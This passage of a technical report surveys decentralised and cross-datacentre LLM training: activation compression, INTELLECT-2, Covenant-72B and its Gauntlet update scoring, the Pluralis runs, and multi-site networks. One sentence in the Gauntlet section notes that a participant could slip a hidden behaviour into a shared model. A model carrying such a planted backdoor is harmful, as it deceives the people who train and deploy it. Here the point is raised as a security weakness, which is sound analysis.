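- The sender subtracts the embedding and transmits one number, 3.
- The receiver looks up (1, 2, 3) in its own copy of the embedding table and adds 3u.

The table must stay fixed so that all copies match, except for a trainable part within the permitted directions. Machines send gradients back in the same compressed form. Pluralis used k = 40 at width 4,096, so it sent about 100 times fewer numbers.

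This constrains the weights severely. The two matrices contain about 5d² of a standard layer's 12d² parameters, and with k = 40 they lose about 99% of their degrees of freedom. Each layer can read all 4,096 dimensions of its input but can write to only 40. Ramasinghe and colleagues defend the constraint by showing that these matrices concentrate in fewer directions even in ordinary training. They also modify AdamW to keep its updates within the permitted directions, and shift those directions slightly every 500 steps to follow the gradient.

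The largest experiment in the paper trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 L4 GPUs spread over four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. Each of the 32 stages held one layer, and neighbouring stages were always in different regions, connected by links of 60–350 Mb/s. Pluralis reports that training was as fast as in a single region with links of at least 16 Gb/s, and that the loss fell equally quickly. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

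This is good evidence that a deep pipeline can run at full speed over slow links, at least with modest chips. A chip ten times faster would need ten times the bandwidth. The evidence on final quality comes from a much smaller 640-million-parameter model, which Pluralis trained to roughly the Chinchilla ratio. It reached a perplexity of 12.53 with compression and 12.61 without. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has also trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers.

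### Mixing clusters with pipelines of weaker machines

*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines this compression with SparseLoCo. Some workers are well-connected clusters that hold the whole model and don't compress their activations. Others are groups of weaker machines that split the model into a pipeline and compress the activations they pass to each other. All workers synchronise every 50 steps.

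The team comes from Covenant AI, which ran Covenant-72B, and the research institute Mila, so the work is also an outside test of Pluralis's idea. These are the losses for a 512-million-parameter model with eight workers:

| Reduction in activation traffic | All workers compress | Half of them compress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 8x | 2.84 | 2.82 |
| 96x | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 768x | 3.07 | 3.00 |

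By the conversion used for DiLoCo, compressing all workers' activations 8-fold is equivalent to needing about 2.2 times the compute, and compressing them 96-fold about 5.2 times. With plain AdamW and averaging at every step, which is closer to Pluralis's set-up, 8-fold compression raised the loss from 2.75 to 2.81, equivalent to needing about 1.5 times the compute.

Pluralis found no penalty with much stronger compression, and it is unclear why the results differ. Obeidi and colleagues left out the shifting directions and the modified AdamW after finding that neither helped under SparseLoCo. The penalty did not shrink in larger models. 8-fold compression raised the loss by about 2% at 178 million parameters, 4% at 512 million and 6% at 1 billion, though the largest run used a smaller batch and fewer workers.

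Longer training may recover much of the lost performance. With 20% more tokens, the mixed set-up reached 2.75 at 8-fold compression. This gain is larger than scaling laws predict, so the compute penalties above may be too high.

Mixing compressed and uncompressed workers helps because compression biases every pipeline's updates in the same way, and the uncompressed workers dilute that bias. It helps only when averaging is infrequent. With averaging at every step, mixing raised the loss from 2.81 to 2.83.

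For a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages, Obeidi and colleagues estimate from simulation that machines on links of 100 Mb/s to 1 Gb/s would spend more than 97% of their time computing. But each stage would have 17.5 billion parameters and need about 140 GB of memory, far more than a consumer card has. With 24 GB cards, the model would need at least 24 stages, and each would do a sixth as much computing while sending the same amount of data.

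### Placing experts on different machines

Developers can also divide a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different machines, because each token uses only a few experts. A router can then send each token's activations to the machines that hold its experts and collect the results. The run can continue if a machine is missing, since the router can choose other experts. Long compares this to dropout, a common technique in which developers deliberately switch off parts of a model during training.

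Network traffic is the main obstacle. Suppose a model has width 4,096 and 32 expert layers, and sends each token to two experts per layer. The machine that handles the rest of the model must then upload about 8.4 million bits per token, counting the forward and backward passes at 16 bits per number. A 60 Mb/s connection would therefore limit training to about seven tokens per second.

Epoch AI lists two attempts: learning@home, a 2020 proposal by Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev, and SPES, a 2025 protocol by Zhang and colleagues. Ryabinin and colleagues later wrote that learning@home requires at least 1 Gb/s and works only with specific architectures.

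### Reinforcement learning with distant workers

Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide, because most of the work requires no exchange of gradients or activations between machines. Developers use it after the main training, often to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the parameters to make each answer more or less likely, depending on how far its score is above or below the mean. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25, so correct answers are 0.75 above it and wrong ones are 0.25 below it.

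Machines can generate answers independently and send back little more than text, which takes only tens of kilobytes even for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The large transfer is sending the new parameters to every machine after each update. To avoid waiting for them, the machines keep generating answers with an older version of the model, since a correct answer from a slightly outdated model is still a useful example.

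Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, first tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose just as they did in ordinary training, even when the answers came from a model four steps old. Prime Intellect then applied the method to QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, using 285,000 mathematics and coding problems. Each round worked as follows:

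1. A central training cluster sent out 62 GB of parameters through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 Mb/s.
2. Contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, using parameters at least two steps old.
3. Trusted validators checked a random sample. Each machine had to submit a compact record of the model's internal values, which the validators recomputed. This can be up to 100 times faster than writing the answer, because they process the whole text at once. Machines that failed the check had to leave the run.
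4. The training cluster made eight updates, with 512 answers each.

In the main run, enough verified answers were ready 29 minutes after each broadcast, and the trainer needed 21 minutes to use them. In a run with shorter answers, both times were about 22 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the trainer was rarely idle in either run.

The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or 82% of the total. One reason is that the system discards a problem if all 16 answers get the same score, since none is better than average. The contributors then have to generate more answers to fill the batch.

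Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* announcement lists four RTX 3090s, which are consumer graphics cards, as sufficient hardware for a contributor. The contributor's connection could still be a problem, because downloading the parameters at 300 Mb/s takes 28 minutes, longer than the trainer needs for a round.

The improvement in the model was small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
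| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gain on AIME 2024 is less than one question out of 30. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, the run's second aim. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the modest gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already received. INTELLECT-2 is therefore much better evidence that the work can be divided than that dividing it produces a better model. The trainer still needed the whole model in one cluster, and the run started from a finished model, so it is debatable whether such runs belong in the same dataset as pre-training over the internet.

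Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, was larger, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Epoch AI notes that the company trained it centrally this time. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe reinforcement learning on up to 512 H200 GPUs. They kept the asynchronous method because waiting for the slowest answer wastes time even inside a data centre. The machines that write answers run as independent servers, so the team expects the software to work across several clusters, but they did not test this over slow links with INTELLECT-3.

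## Models trained over the public internet

Internet runs have grown from small volunteer projects to models with tens of billions of parameters. The table lists the main pre-training runs up to December 2026. The organisers of Pluralis-8B measured its compute themselves, and the other values come from the 6ND rule. "Open" means that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Method | Admission |
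|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 2021 | about 18 million | – | – | 40 | Data parallelism | Approved |
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Up to 14 at a time | DiLoCo, 8-bit updates | Approved |
| Nous test run | December 2024 | 15 billion | – (11,000 steps) | – | – | DisTrO | – |
| Consilience | From May 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | DeMo | Approved |
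| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 GPUs | Pipeline, PowerSGD | Open |
| Covenant-72B | From September 2025 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, on average 16.9 at a time | SparseLoCo | Open |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | Pipeline, sparse averaging | Open |
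| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs | Pipeline, infrequent averaging | Organiser's rented GPUs |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | – | Pipeline, direct routing | Open |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Covenant-72B took about 730 times as much compute.

### From volunteers to INTELLECT-1

A year after the learning@home proposal, *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin et al., 2021) reported that 40 participants had trained sahajBERT, a small Bengali language model. Exchanging its gradient at 16 bits per number takes about ten seconds on a 60 Mb/s upload, so ordinary data parallelism with large batches was good enough.

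INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained in late 2024, is more than 500 times larger. Each participant had eight H100 GPUs, and up to 14 took part at once. Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 inner steps, and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so they computed 82% of the time. With 14 machines and 8 bits per parameter, each machine sends and receives about 18.6 GB per exchange. Doing this in 8.3 minutes takes about 300 Mb/s, five times a typical American home upload speed.

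Nous Research was working on a similar scale. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the company trained a 15-billion-parameter model for 11,000 steps in a December 2024 test run, using DisTrO, its family of low-communication methods, which includes DeMo. On 14 May 2025, Nous Research launched Psyche, a network that coordinates training through the Solana blockchain, and used it to train Consilience. The company planned to open the network to everyone eventually, but Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* says that it would screen compute providers during the test phase.

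### How Covenant-72B worked

The company Covenant AI had practised on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters before it started Covenant-72B on 12 September 2025. Each round had four stages:

1. Every participant took 30 inner steps within a fixed window of 20 minutes, on about 11.8 million tokens.
2. Each participant compressed its update with SparseLoCo to about 2 GB and uploaded it to its own storage space at the company Cloudflare.
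3. A validator scored the updates and selected up to 20.
4. All participants downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, so participants spent 94.5% of their time computing. The run lasted 6,190 rounds, which would take about 91 days at that pace without interruptions.

Although the chips spent a high share of their time computing, they appear to have run well below full speed. By the 6ND rule, processing 11.8 million tokens takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight chips that do this in 20 minutes average 5.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, about 24% of the B200's peak of roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵. This assumes that participants processed exactly the planned batch, which the organisers couldn't observe directly because participants sent in only their updates. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that token counts for the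 run are estimates based on the number of participants, the target batch and a correction for failed uploads.

### Who took part

Anyone could join Covenant-72B without approval, but in practice a participant needed at least eight B200 GPUs. In *Orion-100B*, a report on a rival system from the company Macrocosmos, Cruz puts the cost at about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join".

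On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update in each round and the validator used 16.9 of those updates, so nearly a third went unused. Lidin and colleagues report that at least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. They treat 70 as a minimum because they counted blockchain IDs, which can change owners, but the number of independent owners could be lower if some held several IDs.

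Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people to contribute to AI projects. At Cruz's price, an average of 24.4 participants would together have spent about $2.7 million on computing in 91 days, so few people would have joined without payment. The rewards also helped keep the run full, since newcomers could quickly replace anyone who left.

Participation still fell short of the plan, and the organisers had to change the learning rate during training. The inner learning rate was meant to fall smoothly from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to a tenth of that. With fewer participants, each step covered fewer tokens, so the model needed more steps to reach its target. At around 80,000 inner steps, the organisers therefore held the rate constant for 13,500 steps before letting it fall again. At 110,000 inner steps, the loss began to level off, and they found that lowering the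 outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. An operator with its own cluster knows the batch size in advance, so it can usually settle the schedule before training starts.

### How Gauntlet selects updates

A participant who is paid for each update has a reason to send in a copy or a fake. The validator uses a scoring system, Gauntlet, to decide which updates enter the average:

1. It runs quick checks on everyone, for instance whether the update arrived and whether the participant's model still matches the shared one.
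2. For a random subset of participants, it measures the loss on a small batch of text before and after applying only that participant's update. A useful update lowers the loss.
3. It repeats the measurement on text that the participant was not assigned. An honest update should help more with the assigned text.
4. It combines these results into a long-term rating for each participant, because a single test on a small batch is noisy and each participant is tested only occasionally.
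5. It selects the highest-scoring updates and scales them relative to their median size, so that one very large update can't dominate the average.

Suppose the shared model has a loss of 2.500 on both a participant's assigned text and unassigned text. An honest participant's update might lower the loss to 2.490 on the assigned text and 2.494 on the unassigned text. An update copied from someone else might lower it to 2.495 on the copier's assigned text and 2.494 on the unassigned text. The copied update helps more with the unassigned text, so the copier gets a negative score.

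Gauntlet is well suited to catching laziness and technical faults. It offers less protection against someone who trains honestly but also adds a hidden behaviour to the model, because such an update could still lower the loss on ordinary text.

Cruz reports that Macrocosmos opened a run for a 15-billion-parameter model to everyone in June 2025, and that the run collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks.

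The system also depends heavily on the leading validator, which stores the checkpoints that new participants need. Covenant AI says this validator sometimes ran out of memory because of the model's size, which could leave participants out of sync with the shared model.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI left Bittensor after completing the model, and that Bittensor's token fell 15%. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of using his authority to regain control over the project. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a run that pays participants through someone else's network depends on whoever controls that network.

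### Checking the 70 seconds

The figure of 70 seconds per exchange is inconsistent with the paper's limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, each exchange would take about 12.5 minutes, and participants would compute only 62% of the time.

The paper does not explain this. It also cites an earlier test with an 8-billion-parameter model, 15 participants and the same speed limits, in which communication took 12 seconds. With the same compression, it should have taken about 65 seconds.

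Limits in megabytes per second would give about 94 seconds for the large model and 8 seconds for the small one. Both are far closer to the reported times, though not exact, so a mistake in the units is plausible.

The 70-second figure is probably right and the stated speeds are probably wrong, because Covenant AI separately reported a communication overhead of 6% during the run. A participant needs at least 4.3 Gb/s to download 302 billion bits in 70 seconds. That speed is normal for a rented server with eight B200s, but it is about nine times the stated limit.

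INTELLECT-1 spent 18% of its time on communication, while Covenant-72B spent 5.5%. In each exchange, a Covenant-72B participant received about twice as much data as an INTELLECT-1 participant, in about a seventh of the time. Compression made it possible to train a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, but the shorter waits seem to come mainly from faster connections.

### Quality compared with centrally trained models

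Lidin and colleagues tested several models with the same software. The LLM360 project trained K2, and Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B, both in conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. ARC-Challenge tests school science, HellaSwag tests common sense, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

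| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
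| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 and slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B, which used about 1.75 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. This is a good result for a model trained over the internet. However, the comparison does not show how much the slow links reduced performance, because the models also differ in their data, tokenisers and training recipes.

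Covenant-72B's MMLU score depended heavily on its training recipe. The model scored 62.5 after 1.09 trillion tokens of web text, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. The organisers then trained it on another 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality data, including instructions, mathematics and code, and the score rose to 67.1. Its entire lead on this test therefore came from the last 1.3% of the tokens. Its HellaSwag score fell slightly in the same phase, from 81.4 to 80.6.

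Lidin and colleagues attribute the lower scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande mainly to differences in data and training recipe rather than to the slow links. That may be right, but the same differences could also explain the high scores on the tests where Covenant-72B did well. Its web text came from DCLM, a carefully filtered collection newer than LLaMA-2, and better data could hide a drop in quality caused by infrequent averaging and compression.

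The organisers fine-tuned a chat version separately, and its results were also mixed. It scored higher than K2's chat version on a test of following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but lower on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (55.0 against 69.8).

The centrally trained models in the table are also old. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. DeepSeek-V3 came out nine months before Covenant-72B began training and used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

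The earlier internet runs compare less well. INTELLECT-1 scored below LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model trained with only 1.4 times the compute, on all seven tests in the paper. Consilience's scores are harder to explain, because it used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 yet scored lower on all seven tests and no better than guessing on MMLU.

Part of the reason may be that its training data included code and text in many languages, while the tests are in English. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as still in progress, so the model may not have gone through the final phase of training, when scores often rise. DeMo could also be a cause, since it has been compared with data parallelism only in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters.

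Nous has better evidence from fine-tuning its model Hermes 4.3, which it trained twice, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche nodes. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that communication overlapped entirely with computation, so it added no training time, and that the Psyche version scored higher on a set of tests. But fine-tuning is an easier test than pre-training, so these results do not show what went wrong with Consilience.

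### Runs on single graphics cards

Every participant in INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed a server with eight data-centre GPUs. Pluralis lowered the requirement to one consumer card by splitting the model into pipeline stages and compressing the activations.

According to Pluralis, its first large run, Node0-7.5B, used over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs. But the company's *What is Agora?* gives a total of only 36.6 billion training tokens, or about five per parameter, a quarter of the Chinchilla ratio. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that machines holding the same part of the model had to exchange compressed gradients at every step. The messages were small, but the repeated waiting limited the speed.

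For Pluralis-8B, the company replaced this exchange with one that runs in the background. Every 20 steps, the machines that hold the same stage average 5% of their parameters, a different 5% each time, so they cover the whole stage in 400 steps. Between exchanges, each machine trains its own copy.

The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of system memory, a download speed of 200 Mb/s and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. More than half of them had an RTX 4090 or 5090. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the system processed a steady 170,000 tokens per second for most of the run. For each unit of peak computing power, it processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster of H100s.

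Machines that joined the run had to warm up before their work counted. For 400 steps they only received averaged parameters, and for another 100 they processed data without contributing to the average. At about 49 seconds per step, the warm-up took nearly seven hours. The run had about 60 places and 669 arrivals over five weeks, so the average stay was a little over three days, and machines spent roughly 9% of their time warming up.

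The run also relied heavily on Pluralis, which was supplying 92% of the computing power when the run opened to the public. Contributors later supplied most of the machines in the five middle stages, but Pluralis kept four machines in each of those stages and still ran the first and last stages alone. If all the machines in the run were equally fast, Pluralis was then supplying about 56% of the computing power.

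Pluralis admitted 60 contributors at a time, and 404 of the 612 clients that applied never got in. It limited the number because too many new machines at once can destabilise the network, and extra copies of a stage drift further apart. To keep out bad participants, Pluralis accepted only unmodified copies of its software and gave each machine a temporary digital pass, which it could refuse to renew. Gauntlet instead evaluates the updates participants send, which works even if they have rewritten their software.

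Pluralis-8B comes closer than any other internet run of this size to a controlled test of quality. Avraham and colleagues trained the same model on the same data in a central cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and the central run had a slightly lower loss. Both runs used the same compressed activations and sparse averaging, so the gap measures only the effect of unreliable and unequal machines, not that of compression, on which Pluralis and Covenant AI have found very different results in smaller models.

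The copies of each stage also drifted apart somewhat faster than their average moved, so Avraham and colleagues suggest averaging every 10 steps instead of every 20. The method could probably reach a lower loss than the final 2.41, because the learning-rate schedule covered all 1.3 trillion tokens in the dataset and the rate was still at about 63% of its peak when training stopped.

Orion-100B was a test of speed rather than an attempt to train a useful model. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100 GPUs in five data centres in the United States and ran three copies of a 16-stage pipeline on them. The company stopped the run after two days to save money. The model had by then been trained on 1.1 billion tokens, whereas compute-optimal training for a model of this size would take about 2 trillion.

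The GPUs used 31% of their peak computing power during the training phases, which took 82% of the total time. Exchanging uncompressed updates after every 10 inner steps took the other 18%. Cruz expects that exchanging updates every 100 steps would raise training's share of the time to 98% without affecting quality, but the DiLoCo experiments suggest that longer intervals raise the loss.

Pluralis followed with Pluralis-13B in September 2026, mainly to test a new design in which machines pass their activations directly to one another instead of through central servers. The run used about 1% as much compute as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B, which used the most compute of the three runs from 2026, used about 6% as much as Covenant-72B.

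## Training between distant data centres

A company that owns every site in a run avoids most of the problems of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. It has a few trusted workers, each with thousands of chips, and it can pay for very fast links. According to the technical notes *multicluster training*, Microsoft's network between AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second (Tb/s), 40,000 times as much as a typical business internet connection.

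Powerful workers do need faster links, though. A site with many chips finishes its share of a batch within seconds, which leaves little time to exchange gradients:

link speed needed = parameters × bits per parameter / time allowed for the exchange

If the operator can pay for that speed, the sites can use plain data parallelism, with no loss of quality.

### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI designed a network of distant data centres for a training run that draws 10 gigawatts (GW), more than the largest US power plant can supply. The design would place data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connect them with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

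- **Chips:** 10 GW can power about 51,000 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, or 3.7 million chips. If they run at 30% of their peak speed for 100 days, they perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- **Model:** Epoch AI assumes 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active, and 2,000 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 4 trillion × 2,000 trillion = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.
- **Time per step:** With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
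- **Data per step:** 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits, or 1,150 terabits. Each site sends about twice that in an all-reduce, half in each direction around the ring, so every link carries about 1.15 petabits each way.
- **Transfer time:** At 6 petabits per second (Pb/s), the data take about 190 milliseconds.
- **Delay:** 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds.

The exchange takes a little over 0.2 seconds, about 4.5% of a step. Even if every chip sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than five days longer. In practice the chips could start sending gradients for the model's last layers while still computing those for earlier layers.

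A link of 6 Pb/s has 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. The racks could handle that traffic, because even the smallest site has enough network ports for 44 Pb/s. The batch size is a less certain assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. If the best batch were still 63 million tokens, as for DeepSeek-V3, each step would take only 0.27 seconds, and the exchange would take almost as long as the computing. The operator would then need much more fibre, or a method that synchronises less often.

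The network is cheap next to everything else:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying the fibre, at about $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fibre and casing | $32 million |
| Switches | $120 million |
| **Network total** | **$410 million** |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network adds less than 0.5% to the construction cost, but Epoch AI's figure leaves out optical transceivers, the devices that turn data into light and back. A 6 Pb/s link has 7,500 channels of 800 Gb/s. Each channel needs a transceiver at each end, so 23 links need about 345,000. At an assumed $10,000 each, the transceivers would cost about $3.5 billion and make the network roughly nine times as expensive, though still under 2% of the total.

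*GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on splitting a model between data centres, calls dedicated high-capacity networks impractical because they are expensive and inefficiently used. That is probably right for small clusters, because digging a trench for the cable costs the same however many chips the cable connects. A 1,000 km trench costs about $53 million. At Epoch AI's prices, that is more than a fifth of the cost of two sites that together draw 10 megawatts, but it is negligible for sites that draw gigawatts.

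### Why developers build large sites first

Epoch AI concludes that such a run is feasible, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they resort to it. Every long link is another thing that can fail, and checkpointing and scheduling become more complicated. The operator must also obtain permits from many authorities and find skilled workers in many places.

A single campus is also the safer investment because it can use any training method that works between distant sites, and some that don't. If researchers found a better method that needed more communication, the owner of 23 scattered sites might not be able to use it.

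The arguments for spreading training across distant data centres are mostly about electricity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to reduce their use for about 22 hours a year, but this capacity is scattered. Utilities hesitate to build lines and power plants for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. The largest US transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Data centres can avoid the grid by generating power on site, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than 1 GW itself.

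Developers have so far done roughly what Epoch AI expected. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's gigawatt-scale cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings on one site. Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs, all working in lockstep. While Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, hardware or software problems interrupted the work about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be once every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

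*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join clusters across regions. At a trade show in September 2026, Google described linking its TPU chips across multiple data centres (Lin, 2026, *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips*). The research firm SemiAnalysis had earlier suggested that Google could connect its sites in Ohio with those in Iowa and Nebraska to train one model using several gigawatts of power.

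### What operators have done

Companies publish little about their largest runs, and often leave out the distance between sites. The main documented examples are:

| Run | Date | Sites | Synchronised at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | Several data centres | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | Several clusters | Not disclosed |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 2025 | Several buildings, over 100,000 GPUs | Yes |
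| 340-billion-parameter test (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | Two, 1,000 km apart | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 2025 | Several data centres | Yes |
| 12-billion-parameter test (Google) | 2026 | Four US regions | No |
| Core Automation | November 2026 | About 14,500 km apart | Probably not |

*Gemini* (2023) says that Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. Google used data parallelism between "superpods" of 4,096 chips and divided the model only within each superpod. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer groups of 8,960 chips. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 run several times an hour, but the system could drop the affected chips and resume within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements.

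*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5, against 97% for the first Gemini models. The later run was larger, so distance may not have caused the drop. The distances may also have been short. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini 2.5 needed 2 to 20 groups of chips and suspects that they were in two to four neighbouring buildings.

Meta has published the most detail. Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs in one building, but Llama 4 needed several buildings. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that Meta divided the data between buildings and confined the forms of parallelism that need the most communication to smaller zones. Only 11.3% of the traffic went between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages took at least 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 within one.

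Li and colleagues considered only "lossless" ways to reduce traffic, which leave the training result unchanged, to avoid complicating model developers' work. This rules out DiLoCo and most compression. The same concern probably helps to explain why these methods are missing from the largest documented runs, since a developer training a model on 100,000 GPUs can buy better cables more easily than it can deal with an unexplained rise in the loss.

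Meta expects its next steps to be harder because regions may be more than 200 km apart, with delays of up to several milliseconds, and the links between them may carry an eighth or less of what the machines could send. Meta already loses data packets more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building.

The best way to divide the work also depends on the model. Li and colleagues restricted the links to a sixteenth of full capacity and compared dividing the data between sites with dividing the layers. Dividing the data was 28% faster for a dense 17-billion-parameter model, but dividing the layers was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts. Adding experts increases the volume of gradients that sites must exchange when the data is divided, but doesn't change the size of the activations that pass between layers.

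The evidence on OpenAI, NVIDIA and Chinese groups is thinner. According to *multicluster training*, OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters. The same page quotes an OpenAI paper on power use, which describes large synchronous jobs that can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but the quotation does not mention GPT-4.5. Epoch AI mentions NVIDIA's run, a test of data parallelism, only briefly. *GeoPipe* tested splitting a model by layers over three data centres, using a Huawei software framework and 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips. The test was far too small to show what Chinese developers could do at scale. Microsoft has advertised its network for training across regions, but this does not show that it has completed such a run.

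### Runs that synchronise less often

Google's test across four regions used Decoupled DiLoCo. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a much simpler DiLoCo system that connected three supercomputers with different hardware, networks and job queues. With H = 1,000, communication added only 6%, but after 20,000 steps the model's perplexity was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a centralised run. If H was 1,000 throughout, the sites exchanged updates only 20 times. According to the paper, the practical benefit is that researchers with small allocations on several machines can combine them into one run.

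Core Automation reported a much better result in November 2026. It trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters across sites about 9,000 miles apart, over a 25 Gb/s link. The model's loss, in bits per byte, was about 1% lower than that of a model trained by the standard method with equal compute. Bits per byte measures loss per byte of text instead of per token, so it can be compared between models with different tokenisers.

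Sending a full-model update over that link at 16 bits per parameter takes at least 20 seconds. The distance adds only about 0.07 seconds each way, so bandwidth is by far the larger problem. Exchanging full gradients at every step would be practical only if the steps were very long.

An improvement of 1% is surprisingly large. By the conversion used earlier for DiLoCo, it is about as much as using 1.2 times the compute would give. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo with two workers beat data parallelism by at most about 0.2%. Core Automation's advantage may therefore come partly from a better optimiser or better settings than those of the standard run. Even so, the result is strong evidence that distance alone does not have to harm a model of this size.

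Reinforcement learning is easier still to split between distant data centres. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model, using 16 GPUs for training and 8 in another data centre to generate answers. At first, each of the 8 remote GPUs waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters. When the system sent a single copy between the data centres and distributed it locally, two of them waited 2.5 seconds and the other six waited 0.45 seconds.

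### What the fibre has to deliver

Telecoms engineers plan a long link with a "link budget", which starts with the signal quality the fibre can provide and subtracts losses and a safety margin. Normally the link must deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) asks whether training needs that level of reliability. Reddy simulates four sites that train with DiLoCo and exchange updates through a hub.

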